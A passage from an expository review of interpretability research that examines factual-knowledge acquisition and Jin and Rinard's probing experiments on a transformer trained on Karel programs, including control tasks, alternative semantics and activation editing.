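The model saw the content ten times in every case. Repeating a single rewritten version instead of the original added 3.6 points, and using ten different rewritten versions added only 1.6 more. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than variety during this training, such as clearer writing.

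The celebrity effect may explain why variety mattered so much less here than in the biographies. A model trained on large amounts of natural text may have learned from well-covered facts how to store other facts, so it may benefit less from seeing each new fact in several wordings. Many of these facts may also have appeared earlier in Kimi K2's training data.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided the problem of earlier exposure by using invented facts. They resumed training OLMo, an open model, on its usual data and inserted passages about fictional entities. Each passage appeared ten times, either in identical form or in ten paraphrases. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the correct endings of test sentences.

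Identical passages raised this probability more, even for reworded test sentences, but the model also forgot them faster. When the experiment ended after 2,000 steps, varied wording had worked about as well as identical passages. But ten exposures gave the model far fewer chances to memorise exact sentences than the biography experiments did, and completing a sentence is easier than answering a question.

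Some of the benefit of paraphrasing may come from not showing a model the same input twice. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) replaced random tokens in the input on each pass but still trained the model to predict the original next tokens. On documents about 24 fictitious companies, a model with ordinary training scored 13.6%. Paraphrases amounting to nine times the original text raised the score to 22.4%, while replacing tokens in the original text raised it to 26.8%. In another comparison in the paper, tenfold paraphrasing scored 27.4%, about the same as token replacement, so it is uncertain which method is better.

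Random corruption helped about as much as paraphrasing, even though it does not restate any facts. One possible reason, from the biography account, is that a model that cannot rely on the exact words before a fact has more to gain from linking the fact to the name. Pulivarthi and colleagues did not look inside the models to check this. Combining corruption and paraphrasing worked best, so paraphrases seem to have some further benefit.

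*It's All Training* (2026) found a larger benefit from rewriting, but its comparison is less controlled. A 600-million-parameter model was trained on text generated mostly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and an identical model was trained on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia. The first model scored at least 16 points higher on multiple-choice tests. The generated text also contained questions, answers and exercises, any of which could have caused the difference.

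### Correlated and contradictory facts

In the biographies, a person's name is unrelated to their birth city, but real names often suggest a nationality. A probe trained on half of a set of real people could therefore guess some of the other half's birthplaces from their names alone, even if the model had stored nothing about them. A study that repeated the name probe on real people would need to use the accuracy of such guesses as its baseline. Testing a model with questions has the same problem, since the model can sometimes guess a person's university correctly from their birthplace.

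Natural text also contains contradictions, because sources make mistakes and facts change. The studies of real facts mostly avoid these contradictions. Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because a single snapshot contains few of them, and Calderon and colleagues kept only questions with one stable answer.

Gottesman and colleagues tested contradictions between a prompt and the training text. For example, they told a model that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it to complete "The capital of France is". The model was less likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had often appeared together in training. Pham and colleagues describe a similar competition between stronger and weaker signals, but in their study both answers were in the training data, which consisted of invented biographies.

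None of these studies tested the central explanation from the biography experiments, that a model can answer questions about a fact only if it has linked the fact to the name. Testing this on natural text would require finding facts that a model can complete in context but not recall, and checking whether a probe fails to read them from the name. Gottesman and colleagues have released their models, intermediate checkpoints and annotated training text, so other researchers could run this test and intervene on the models' hidden states.

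## A transformer trained to write Karel programs

Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on text that gave each Karel program with grids from before and after it ran, but never a grid from in between. The intermediate states can still be worked out from the program and its input, unlike an invented person's birthplace, which a model can learn only if the training text gives it. Jin and Rinard then looked for these states in the model's activations.

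They published two versions of the experiment. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used mostly very short programs. The 2024 conference paper used longer ones and measured more about each state:

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training programs | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Instructions per program | 1 to 8, average 2.5 | 6 to 10 |
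| Correct programs at the end of training | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| What the probes predict | Robot's direction | Direction, offset from the start, obstacle ahead |
| Probes | Linear | Linear, and with one or two hidden layers |

Accuracy was higher in 2023 partly because the tests were easier. About half of the test programs had a single instruction, and the model solved all of those. It solved 85.6% of the tests based on eight instructions.

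### The Karel language

Karel is a teaching language developed at Stanford in the 1970s. Its programs steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid in which some squares contain obstacles or markers. Jin and Rinard used five instructions:

- `move` takes the robot one square forward, or does nothing if an obstacle is in the way.
- `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn the robot 90 degrees.
- `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove one marker on the robot's square, which can hold up to ten.

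The full Karel grammar, which *InnateCoder* (2025) reproduces, also has loops and conditions, such as "while", "repeat" and "if". With these, the number of steps in a run can depend on the grid. Jin and Rinard left them out, so each instruction runs exactly once, in the order written, and produces one new state. This let them match every instruction with a state of the robot's world.

### Program traces and abstract interpretation

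Small-step semantics defines a programming language by what each instruction does to the current state:

sᵢ = exec(tokenᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

Here s₀ is the input grid and sᵢ is the state after instruction i. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the program trace. In this approach, a program's meaning is the collection of its traces on all possible inputs.

Take the program `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. The robot starts at (0, 0) facing east, where the first number counts squares to the east and the second counts squares to the north. Suppose the only obstacle nearby is at (2, 0):

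| After | Position | Direction | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | East | No |
| `move` | (1, 0) | East | Yes |
| `turnRight` | (1, 0) | South | No |
| `move` | (1, −1) | South | No |

Training text for this program would contain the three instructions and the grids for the first and last rows, but not the grids for the two rows in between.

Abstract interpretation is a technique for tracking only some properties of a program's state. For example, the signs alone are enough to work out that −3 × 5 is negative. The abstract state in the 2024 experiment consists of the robot's direction, its offset from its starting square and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. A full state also includes every marker and obstacle on the grid.

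Some of these properties are harder to track than others. The direction depends only on the starting direction and the turns, while the offset also depends on whether an obstacle blocked any of the moves. Whether an obstacle is ahead depends on the robot's position, its direction and the grid. The abstract state leaves out markers, so the probes can't show whether the model represents what `putMarker` and `pickMarker` do.

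### The training data

Jin and Rinard ran each random program on five random grids. Each training example lists the five pairs of input and output grids, with one token per square, followed by the program. The model had 350 million parameters and used the CodeGen architecture, a transformer design for code. They trained it from random parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens, or almost six passes through the data.

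The pairs of grids resemble the unit tests that Bender and Koller allowed as an exception, but this model had no built-in way to interpret them. It was trained only to predict the next token, whether that token represented a grid square or an instruction.

Most of the tokens are grid squares, since ten grids contain 640 squares and a program has at most ten instructions. The model can predict the output grids better if it infers what the program does before the program appears. In the 2023 version, the model predicted each output grid better than the one before it, so it was using the earlier input and output grids to infer something about the program.

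### From repetition to correct programs

The 2024 test used 10,000 new sets of grids, generated by programs of 1 to 10 instructions. The model wrote a program for each by always choosing its most probable next instruction, a method called greedy decoding. A program counted as correct if it turned all five inputs into the right outputs, even if it differed from the program that had generated them. Jin and Rinard divide training into three phases:

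| Phase | Share of training | Correct programs | Variety of the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | First 50% | About 10% | Often highly repetitive |
| Syntax acquisition | 50% to 75% | Rises from 10% to 25% | Rises sharply |
| Semantics acquisition | Last 25% | Rises from 25% to 92.4% | Roughly constant |

At one point in the babbling phase, the model answered every test with nine `pickMarker` instructions. This program sometimes counts as correct because the robot hides the markers on its own square, and hidden markers don't affect the score. If the lengths of the random test programs are spread evenly from 1 to 10, about 12% of them contain no `move` and have turns that cancel out. A program with no visible effect passes all of these tests, which probably explains why accuracy started near 10%.

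The term "syntax acquisition" is a little misleading, because the model could not make grammatical errors. Any sequence of the five instructions is a valid Karel program in this experiment, and the test allowed the model to output only program tokens. The model was learning which instructions are likely and how to vary them.

By the end of training, the model's programs were shorter on average than the ones that had generated the grids. In an example from the 2023 version of the paper, the model found an equivalent program with two fewer instructions. Jin and Rinard argued that a model that merely repeated the statistics of its training text would not do this.

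The 2024 paper acknowledges that greedy decoding explains part of the effect. When each instruction is chosen at random from five, every extra instruction makes a particular program five times less likely. An ideal statistical predictor would therefore also tend to generate short programs that fit the grids. But identifying which short programs fit still requires some information about what the instructions do.

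### Reading the robot's state from the model

After roughly every 5% of training, Jin and Rinard had the model write programs and recorded its hidden states at each instruction. They averaged these over all layers to get one vector of 1,024 numbers. They ran each unfinished program on its five input grids to get the true states, and trained probes to predict the abstract states from the vector. They trained the probes on programs the model wrote for the training examples and tested them on programs it wrote for the test set.

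The score, which they call semantic content, is the geometric mean of the accuracy on the three properties:

S = (a₁ × a₂ × a₃)^(1/3)

Accuracies of 89.1%, 93.3% and 79.5%, for example, give a score of 87.1%. At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1% and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%.

The higher scores may partly reflect computation by the probes themselves, which Jin and Rinard tested for with alternative semantics.

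These scores are for what the paper calls the current state, the state after the instruction the model is about to write. For the state after the last instruction the model has read, the scores were slightly higher, at 64.4%, 83.6% and 85.6%.

The probe scores rose with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, the correlation was strong for all three probes (R² = 0.904, 0.886 and 0.821, from the simplest to the most complex). In the first half, the scores were erratic and sometimes high, because the model wrote so few different programs that a probe could learn the effects of each one.

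The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from about ten checkpoints in a single training run, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. Better programs may also make the probe's task easier. The model's input includes the output grids, and only a correct program ends in the states they show, so a correct program's states are easier to guess from the grids alone.

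### States that never appeared as outputs

A model might appear to track a program's state when it is only recalling states from its training data. For example, if its training data included the output of `turnRight`, `move`, the model could recall the state after `move` when it later wrote `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`.

Jin and Rinard designed the 2024 training data to prevent this. Every training program had at least six instructions, so no output grid showed the result of a shorter program. If the model relied entirely on recall, probes should fail on the first five states of a program. The table shows the accuracy of the probe with two hidden layers:

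| State after instruction | Result of a program this long in training? | Direction | Offset | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 89.1% | 93.3% | 79.5% |
| 2 | No | 87.3% | 85.7% | 78.2% |
| 3 | No | 86.8% | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| 4 | No | 87.3% | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| 5 | No | 87.1% | 74.9% | 80.4% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.6% | 73.6% | 80.5% |
| 7 | Yes | 84.3% | 68.2% | 79.3% |
| 8 | Yes | 75.0% | 62.9% | 80.2% |

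The probe did at least as well on the first five states as on the later ones. Accuracy on the offset fell steadily, as expected if the model works through the program and accumulates errors.

The model also shows signs of recall. The linear probe's accuracy on direction rose from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, the shortest length in the training data. Only 5⁶ = 15,625 programs have six instructions, and about 100,000 of the training programs were that long, so the model saw most of them several times. But the training data covered only about 1% of the possible programs with ten instructions. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model recalls some states and infers others.

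The design prevents the model from recalling the result of a short program directly, but the model could have learned what short programs do from longer ones with the same effect. For example, a `move` followed by five `putMarker` instructions leaves the robot in the same place as a `move` alone. To learn from such examples, though, the model would first have to learn that `putMarker` doesn't move the robot, which is already part of the semantics.

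Some of the accuracies are also less impressive than they look. If the first instruction is random, the robot stays on its starting square at least 80% of the time, so a probe could score well on the first offset by always predicting no movement. Under the same assumption, always predicting that the robot still faces its starting direction would be right 60% of the time. The probe with two hidden layers reached 89.1% on direction, but the linear probe reached only 46.7%.

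Accuracy on obstacles hardly changed with depth, although knowing what is in front of the robot requires knowing where the robot is. Much of that accuracy may come from predicting the more common answer, and Jin and Rinard do not report how often the answer was "no". The results for direction and later offsets are therefore better evidence that the model tracks the program.

### States of instructions not yet written

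Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict states one and two steps beyond the current one. Greedy decoding makes this a well-defined task, because the grids and the model's parameters fully determine which instructions it will write. They compared the probes with a baseline that knows the true current state and predicts that nothing will change:

| | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
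|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Repeating the true current state | 100.0% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

Only the probe with two hidden layers beat the baseline, and it did so only at two steps, by just 1.7 percentage points. Jin and Rinard also note that the baseline's accuracy fell faster than the probes'. They conclude that the model encodes information about what it "intends" to write.

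The baseline is hard to beat because it uses the true current state, while the probe has to decode that state from the hidden states. Suppose the probe could decode only the current state, with 82.3% accuracy, and its output were used unchanged as the prediction for two steps later. If its errors were unrelated to the later changes, the prediction would be correct about 0.823 × 0.756 = 62% of the time, not counting errors that happened to match the later state. The probe's actual accuracy of 77.3% is much higher, so the hidden states probably contain information about what comes next.

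That information could be only the robot's destination, not a plan for reaching it. The model has already read the output grids, which show where the robot must end up. Since most of its programs are correct and none is long, a state two steps ahead is often at or near the end. One could check this by testing the probes only on states well before the end, or on programs that take different routes to the same square, but no such test is reported for either version of the experiment.

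An appendix to the 2024 paper describes a related experiment. Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and made the model follow the original random program instead of choosing its own instructions. For the probe with two hidden layers, the scores were:

| State | Normal conditions | Empty outputs, original program |
|---|---|---|
| After the last instruction read | 85.6% | 82.5% |
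| After the next instruction | 82.3% | 63.8% |
| Two steps after that | 77.3% | 53.9% |

The score for instructions the model had already read hardly changed. This is good evidence that the probe's success does not depend on the model working backwards from the output grids. The scores for later states fell sharply, so most of the information about them must come from the output grids, from the model's own choice of instructions, or from both. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

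In another test, they kept the output grids but still made the model follow the original program. Scores fell again, especially for current and future states. This fits the idea that the hidden states reflect what the model would have written, but random instructions are also harder to predict than the model's own choices, which alone would lower the scores.

The 2023 version found a larger advantage for the probe. When the linear probe correctly identified the current direction, it was right about the direction one step later 68.4% of the time and two steps later 61.0%. The best possible guesses from the current direction alone would have been right 62.2% and 40.7% of the time. However, counting only the cases where the probe had the current direction right may have selected easier programs. The model's programs also averaged only 1.6 instructions, so a state two steps ahead was usually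 close to the end of the program.

Studies of other models have also found information about future text, but how far ahead it extends varies widely. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that on text from a context-free grammar, hidden states mainly reflect the next few tokens. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) could predict the outcome of a coding agent's edits up to about 25 steps in advance.

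### Whether the model uses the states

Jin and Rinard did not intervene on the model, so their results show only that current and future states are decodable, not that the model uses them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies the same distinction to planning, and relies on activation patching to show that a model uses the decodable information.

In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard called it an open question whether the model uses its representation of the robot's world to solve the task. He said the results are consistent with that, but "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question." In the same article, Jin acknowledged that the programming language was very simple and the model relatively small. Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), concludes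 only that models can learn the latent variables behind their training text.

To test whether the model uses its representation of the robot's direction, researchers could start with the program `move`, `turnRight`, after which the robot faces south. They would edit the hidden states to represent the robot as facing north, then check whether the model wrote the turns needed from that direction. Jin and Rinard cite a similar experiment on the board game Othello, in which researchers edited a model's representation of the board and the model's next moves fitted the edited board. Jin and Rinard's own probes could not guide such an edit directly, because they read an average over all the layers, which is not present at any single layer. Researchers would first have to find where particular layers represent the robot's direction.

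Even then, a narrow edit might have no effect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes patching experiments on GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid world. Probes could decode the state of the grid. The researchers then copied in activations from runs in which the agent or its goal was in a different place. Copying one layer at a time changed none of 456 actions, while copying all the layers changed the action every time. The researchers suggest that information about the grid is spread over many layers. But copying every layer replaces far more than the agent's or goal's position, so the all-layer result does not show that the model uses the representation the probes found.

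## Testing whether the meaning is in the model or in the probe

Jin and Rinard trained their Karel probes on the robot's true state after each instruction. A probe could learn the rules of the language from these labels. Suppose the model's hidden states record only that the robot started facing east and that the program so far is `move`, `turnRight`. A probe that has learned that `turnRight` changes east to south can output "south" even if the model never represented the new direction.

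Jin and Rinard call this rival explanation the syntactic record hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the hidden states contain only the grids and the text of the program, and the probe learns to execute the instructions. It is a serious rival because their most accurate probe had two hidden layers and was trained on 100,000 program traces.

Measuring the information in the hidden states cannot settle the matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a formula from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) that splits a probe's loss into three terms:

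loss = H(s) − I(s; h) + E

H(s) is the uncertainty about the robot's state s, I(s; h) is the information that the hidden state h carries about it, and E is the error the probe makes in using that information. The input grid and the instructions fully determine the robot's state, so a hidden state that records both completely carries all the information about s. H(s) and I(s; h) then cancel, and the whole loss is the probe's error. The same is true of the states the robot would pass through under any other set of rules. Evidence that the model has worked out the real states therefore has to be that they are *easier* for a probe to extract than states the probe would have to compute itself.

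Restricting probes to linear functions limits how much they can compute. But researchers dispute the preference for simple probes, because a model may encode a variable in a form that a linear probe can't read. Jin and Rinard wanted a test that would also work for more powerful probes.

### Control tasks with random labels

The usual test comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, for parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. ELMo had no reason to learn these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with which word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

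| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first three probes look equally good on the real task, but the two with large hidden layers could have memorised almost any set of tags. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

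Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for part of speech was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which a probe can use to guess the part of speech.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. Memorisation is the best method for the control task, so the task is a poor imitation of real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the probe reads a model with random parameters, so the control score reflects the hidden states as well as the probe. Even so, the survey *Understanding AI from the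 Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

Control tasks with random labels do not help determine whether the probe in the Karel experiment reads states the model had worked out or executes a record of the program. If each state were given a random label, the labels would have no connection to the instructions, so the probe would fail in either case. Low control accuracy would show only that the probe had not memorised its labels.

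Some of the bracket experiments have the same limitation. Jiang shuffled whole sequences of depth labels among Dyck strings. Control probes then scored between 24.2% and 24.3%, no better than guessing from position, while the real probes reached 100%. The comparison rules out memorisation, but a probe that counted brackets in a stored copy of the string would have produced the same results.

A control has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could predict success from a state's position alone, so one control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate unchanged. In the Karel experiment, the shortcut is for the probe to execute the program itself, so the control labels should also come from executing the program.

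### Changing what the instructions mean

Jin and Rinard therefore kept the programs and the hidden states as they were and changed the meanings of the instructions. They created two alternative semantics:

| Instruction | Effect under "flip" | Effect under "adversarial" |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | Move | Turn left |
| `turnRight` | Turn left | Move |
| `turnLeft` | Turn right | Turn right |
| `putMarker` | Put marker | Turn left |
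| `pickMarker` | Pick marker | Turn right |

They then ran every program again from the same input grids:

s′ᵢ = exec_alt(tokenᵢ, s′ᵢ₋₁), with s′₀ = s₀

A new probe was trained to predict the new states s′ from the original hidden states. Both sets of new rules use only effects that already exist in Karel, and a program still runs one instruction at a time in the order written. If the hidden states are only a record, a probe should be able to learn the new rules as easily as the old ones.

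Under the three sets of rules, the program `move`, `turnRight`, `move` from the previous section goes as follows:

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), east |
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (1, 0), east | (0, 0), north |
| `turnRight` | (1, 0), south | (1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, −1), south | (1, 1), north | (0, 1), west |

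At the end of training, the probes scored as follows on the current state, the one after the instruction the model is about to write:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Probes were also more accurate under the original semantics for states one and two steps earlier and later. Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states are aligned with the original semantics, and they reject the syntactic record hypothesis.

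Other researchers have changed the meanings of instructions to test models directly. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses a test called KeywordSwap, which supplies altered rules for a programming language in the prompt to see whether a model follows them or the rules it learned in training. Jin and Rinard, by contrast, changed only the probe's labels and never showed their model the altered rules.

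### What a gap of 1.7 points can show

With two hidden layers, the probe's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points under flip. The test set had 10,000 sets of grids, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. But the results come from one training run, and another run might have given a different gap. The gap tended to grow as the model wrote more correct programs (R² = 0.63, p = 0.011), but that correlation was calculated from only about ten checkpoints of the same run.

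The gap can be small even if the model, not the probe, computes most of the original state, because flipped states are closely related to the original ones. If no obstacle interferes, exchanging left and right turns reflects the robot's path across the line it faced along at the start. In the example, (1, −1) facing south becomes (1, 1) facing north. A probe that can read the original state and the starting direction can therefore work out the flipped state without executing any instructions. Obstacles can prevent this. If there were one at (1, 1), the flipped robot would stop at (1, 0), and the probe could not work that out from the original state.

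Reflection may also explain why the gap shrinks from 5.9 points with the linear probe to 1.7 with the largest probe. Reflection swaps north and south if the robot started out facing east or west, and swaps east and west otherwise. A probe has to combine two facts to distinguish these cases, and a linear function of separately encoded facts generally cannot do this.

The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much the model computed. A model that represented every state perfectly could produce no gap if the probe was good at reflection. The test depends on whether there is any gap that the record hypothesis can't explain.

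The flip test corrects for the probes' occasional high scores early in training, which are misleading. The flip probes scored about equally well at that stage, as expected if the probes had just learned the effects of a few repeated programs. A gap between the original and flip probes appeared only later, as the model learned to write correct programs.

### A causal model of the probing experiment

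In the sequel, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard analyse this reasoning with a structural causal model, a diagram showing which quantities influence which others. According to Jin's thesis, the main innovation was to combine the process that generated the training text and the steps of the probing experiment in a single causal model. In the Karel experiment, the rules of the language affect a probe's score through the model's training text, the probe's training labels and the labels used to score the probe.

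An ordinary probing score mixes all three. Changing the rules after the language model has finished training changes both sets of labels but not the hidden states. A new probe trained under the changed rules therefore loses any help that the model's training gave for the original rules. Subtracting its score from the original probe's score is meant to isolate the part that came through the language model.

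The subtraction works only if the baseline is valid, and the sequel sets out formal conditions for this. The need for them is easy to see. Let E(original) and E(alternative) be the accuracies that a probe would reach if the hidden states were only a record. If the record hypothesis is true, the measured gap is:

E(original) − E(alternative)

A positive gap refutes the record hypothesis only if the alternative rules are at least as easy to learn as the original ones, because the hypothesis then predicts a gap of zero or less. If the alternative rules are harder, the hypothesis also predicts a positive gap.

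For random programs, flip appears to meet this condition. Left and right turns are equally common, so exchanging them should make the task neither easier nor harder. The adversarial semantics does not. In the original language, two of the five instructions turn the robot, while under the adversarial rules four of them do. The direction is therefore harder to guess from the start. The table shows how often the best guess would be right after a number of random instructions, for someone who knew only the starting direction:

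| Random instructions | Original or flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 29% | 27% |

A probe that executes a record must also track twice as many turns. This extra difficulty may partly explain the larger gaps for the adversarial semantics, such as 12.4 points with one hidden layer. According to an appendix to the sequel, the earlier paper's adversarial semantics may just be harder. A fairer alternative would shuffle the five original effects among the instructions, so that exactly two instructions still turned the robot and one still moved it.

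In the 2024 conference paper, the gap between the original and adversarial scores was erratic and often negative early in training. Jin and Rinard suggest that some collections of programs are easier under one set of rules than under the other. The gap thus depends on both which programs the model writes and what its hidden states contain.

### Removing the output grids

Even the flip comparison is flawed in its main version, because the prompt contains output grids computed under the original rules. If the model writes `move`, `turnRight`, `move` and the program is correct, one of those grids shows the robot at (1, −1), facing south. If the hidden states merely kept a copy of that grid, the original probe could read the final state directly. The flip probe would have to reflect it, and obstacles could make the reflection wrong. The original probe could therefore do better even if the model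 never executed anything. The sequel acknowledges this problem too.

The conference paper has a control for it in an appendix. As the previous section described, Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and made the model follow the original random programs. They also trained probes on the alternative semantics in this condition. The fairest scores to compare are those for the state after the last instruction the model has read, since it can't know which random instruction comes next:

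| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60.5% | 59.8% | 51.5% |
| One hidden layer | 79.8% | 79.5% | 64.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.7% |

The flip gap almost disappeared. For the state after the next instruction, it was 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 points for the three probes, compared with 5.9, 2.3 and 1.7 in the main experiment. Most of the original gap must therefore have come from the output grids, the change of programs, or both. In the sequel, swapping left and right turns similarly produced differences that were only noise around zero.

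A probe with hidden layers could be reading the original state and reflecting it, so the missing gap in the flip test does not confirm the record hypothesis. The adversarial gaps for the state after the next instruction stayed large, at 7.0, 12.2 and 12.5 points, but the adversarial baseline is harder for reasons unrelated to the model.

More informative results come from the linear probe, which is less able to execute a program or reflect a path. Jin and Rinard broke its scores down by the number of instructions. These are the gaps for the robot's direction alone, in percentage points, with the output grids removed:

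| Instructions read | Original minus flip | Original minus adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 16.1 |

The flip column is the paper's best evidence against the idea that the model holds only a record. The programs were random and the output grids had been removed, so a probe reading only a record should have done equally well with both sets of rules at every length. Instead, it did slightly better with the original rules, and this advantage grew over the first five instructions. No output grid in the training data showed the result of so short a program, so the model could not have looked these states up directly. The linear probe's overall flip gap was only 0.7 points, but it also rose with the share of correct programs during training (R² = 0.84).

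After five instructions, differences in guessing account for only about 2 of the 16 points in the adversarial column. The rest could come from the model's knowledge of the original rules, the additional turns a probe must add up, or both.

The control with empty output grids supports a more limited conclusion than Jin's claim, in the thesis, of strong evidence that language models learn such latent variables. The hidden states probably contain more than a record, at least for the robot's direction, but these experiments don't show how much of the largest probe's 82% accuracy comes from the model. The evidence is even weaker for the robot's position, where the linear probe's flip gap was at most about half a point at every length.

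### Editing the board in an Othello model

Jin and Rinard's semantic probing intervention changes the labels, not the language model. It can help show whether the model or the probe computed a variable, but it cannot show whether the model uses that variable. In the bracket models, accuracy barely changed when researchers removed a decodable variable, which shows that a model can compute a variable without relying on it much.

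Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello to test directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, given only as lists of moves. A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%. On a network with random parameters, the same type of probe had an error rate of about 26%.

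They then edited the hidden states x during a run until the probe reported a board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction, L is the probe's loss when B′ is treated as the right answer, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at the last move in each layer from the fourth onward, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the real board. If the model uses the board it represents, the next moves it predicts should be legal on B′.

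Li and colleagues counted illegal moves that the model predicted and legal moves that it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edited model made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when they scored its unedited predictions against the edited board. On another 1,000 boards that legal play could never produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The second result is stronger evidence, because the edit can't have worked there by turning one record of a legal game into another.

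Linear probes had done badly on this model, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes could decode the board when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Adding simple vectors to the hidden states was then enough to control the model's moves.

Canby, Davies and colleagues, in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, found that edits of this type involve a trade-off between changing a variable thoroughly and leaving other variables alone. An edit that fails may have been incomplete, and one that works may also have changed something else.

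## Programs with variables and models of real code

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on programs with variables and edited its internal states. Jin and Rinard used Karel programs without variables, branches or loops, and did not edit the states they found in their model. Models trained on code written by people are harder to test, because they can often get the answer from the values, names and comments in that code.

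### Following a chain of variables

Each program has 16 lines that assign either a digit or an earlier variable to a letter. The last line asks for the value of one variable. A shortened program might read:

```
b = 8
q = b
k = 3
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z = q, q = b and b = 8. This chain has three steps, and chains in the experiment have one to four. The programs also contain distractors, which can be single assignments such as k = 3 or whole chains that branch off from the correct one. The training text includes the final answer but not the value of q, so the model has to infer that value.

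The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. It learned from 450,000 programs in three phases:

- In the first 800 training steps, it learned only to answer with a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits.
- Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near there until about step 14,000. The model mostly answered with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top.
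- After that, it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy eventually passed 99.9%.

Five more runs from other random starting points went through the same phases.

To trace the 8 through the model, Wu, Geiger and Millière used activation patching. They patched in single hidden states from a run in which the 8 was a different digit, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In general, the value moved along the chain as it passed through the layers:

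1. It started at the `8` in `b = 8`.
2. In the middle layers, attention moved it to the `b` in `q = b`.
3. A layer or two later, it reached the `q` in `z = q`.
4. By layer 10, it had reached the `z` in the question.
5. In the last layer, attention moved it to the colon, where the model gives its answer.

One attention head took part in both the second and third steps of a chain, so the model reuses at least some of the mechanism. The evidence is weaker for chains of four steps, where patching traced the value only partway, perhaps because the model spreads it over several positions.

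A narrower edit also worked. Of 512 dimensions, the team picked 10 that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the digit dimensions changed the answer as intended 92% of the time, and swapping only the name dimensions did so 87% of the time. This is good evidence that the model uses both pieces of information.

The shortcut from the second phase persisted. When the answer was on the first line, the early layers often moved the value directly to the colon. The model also did badly on such programs if they were much shorter or longer than those in training. When the chain started on a later line, the model could follow it for up to 13 steps.

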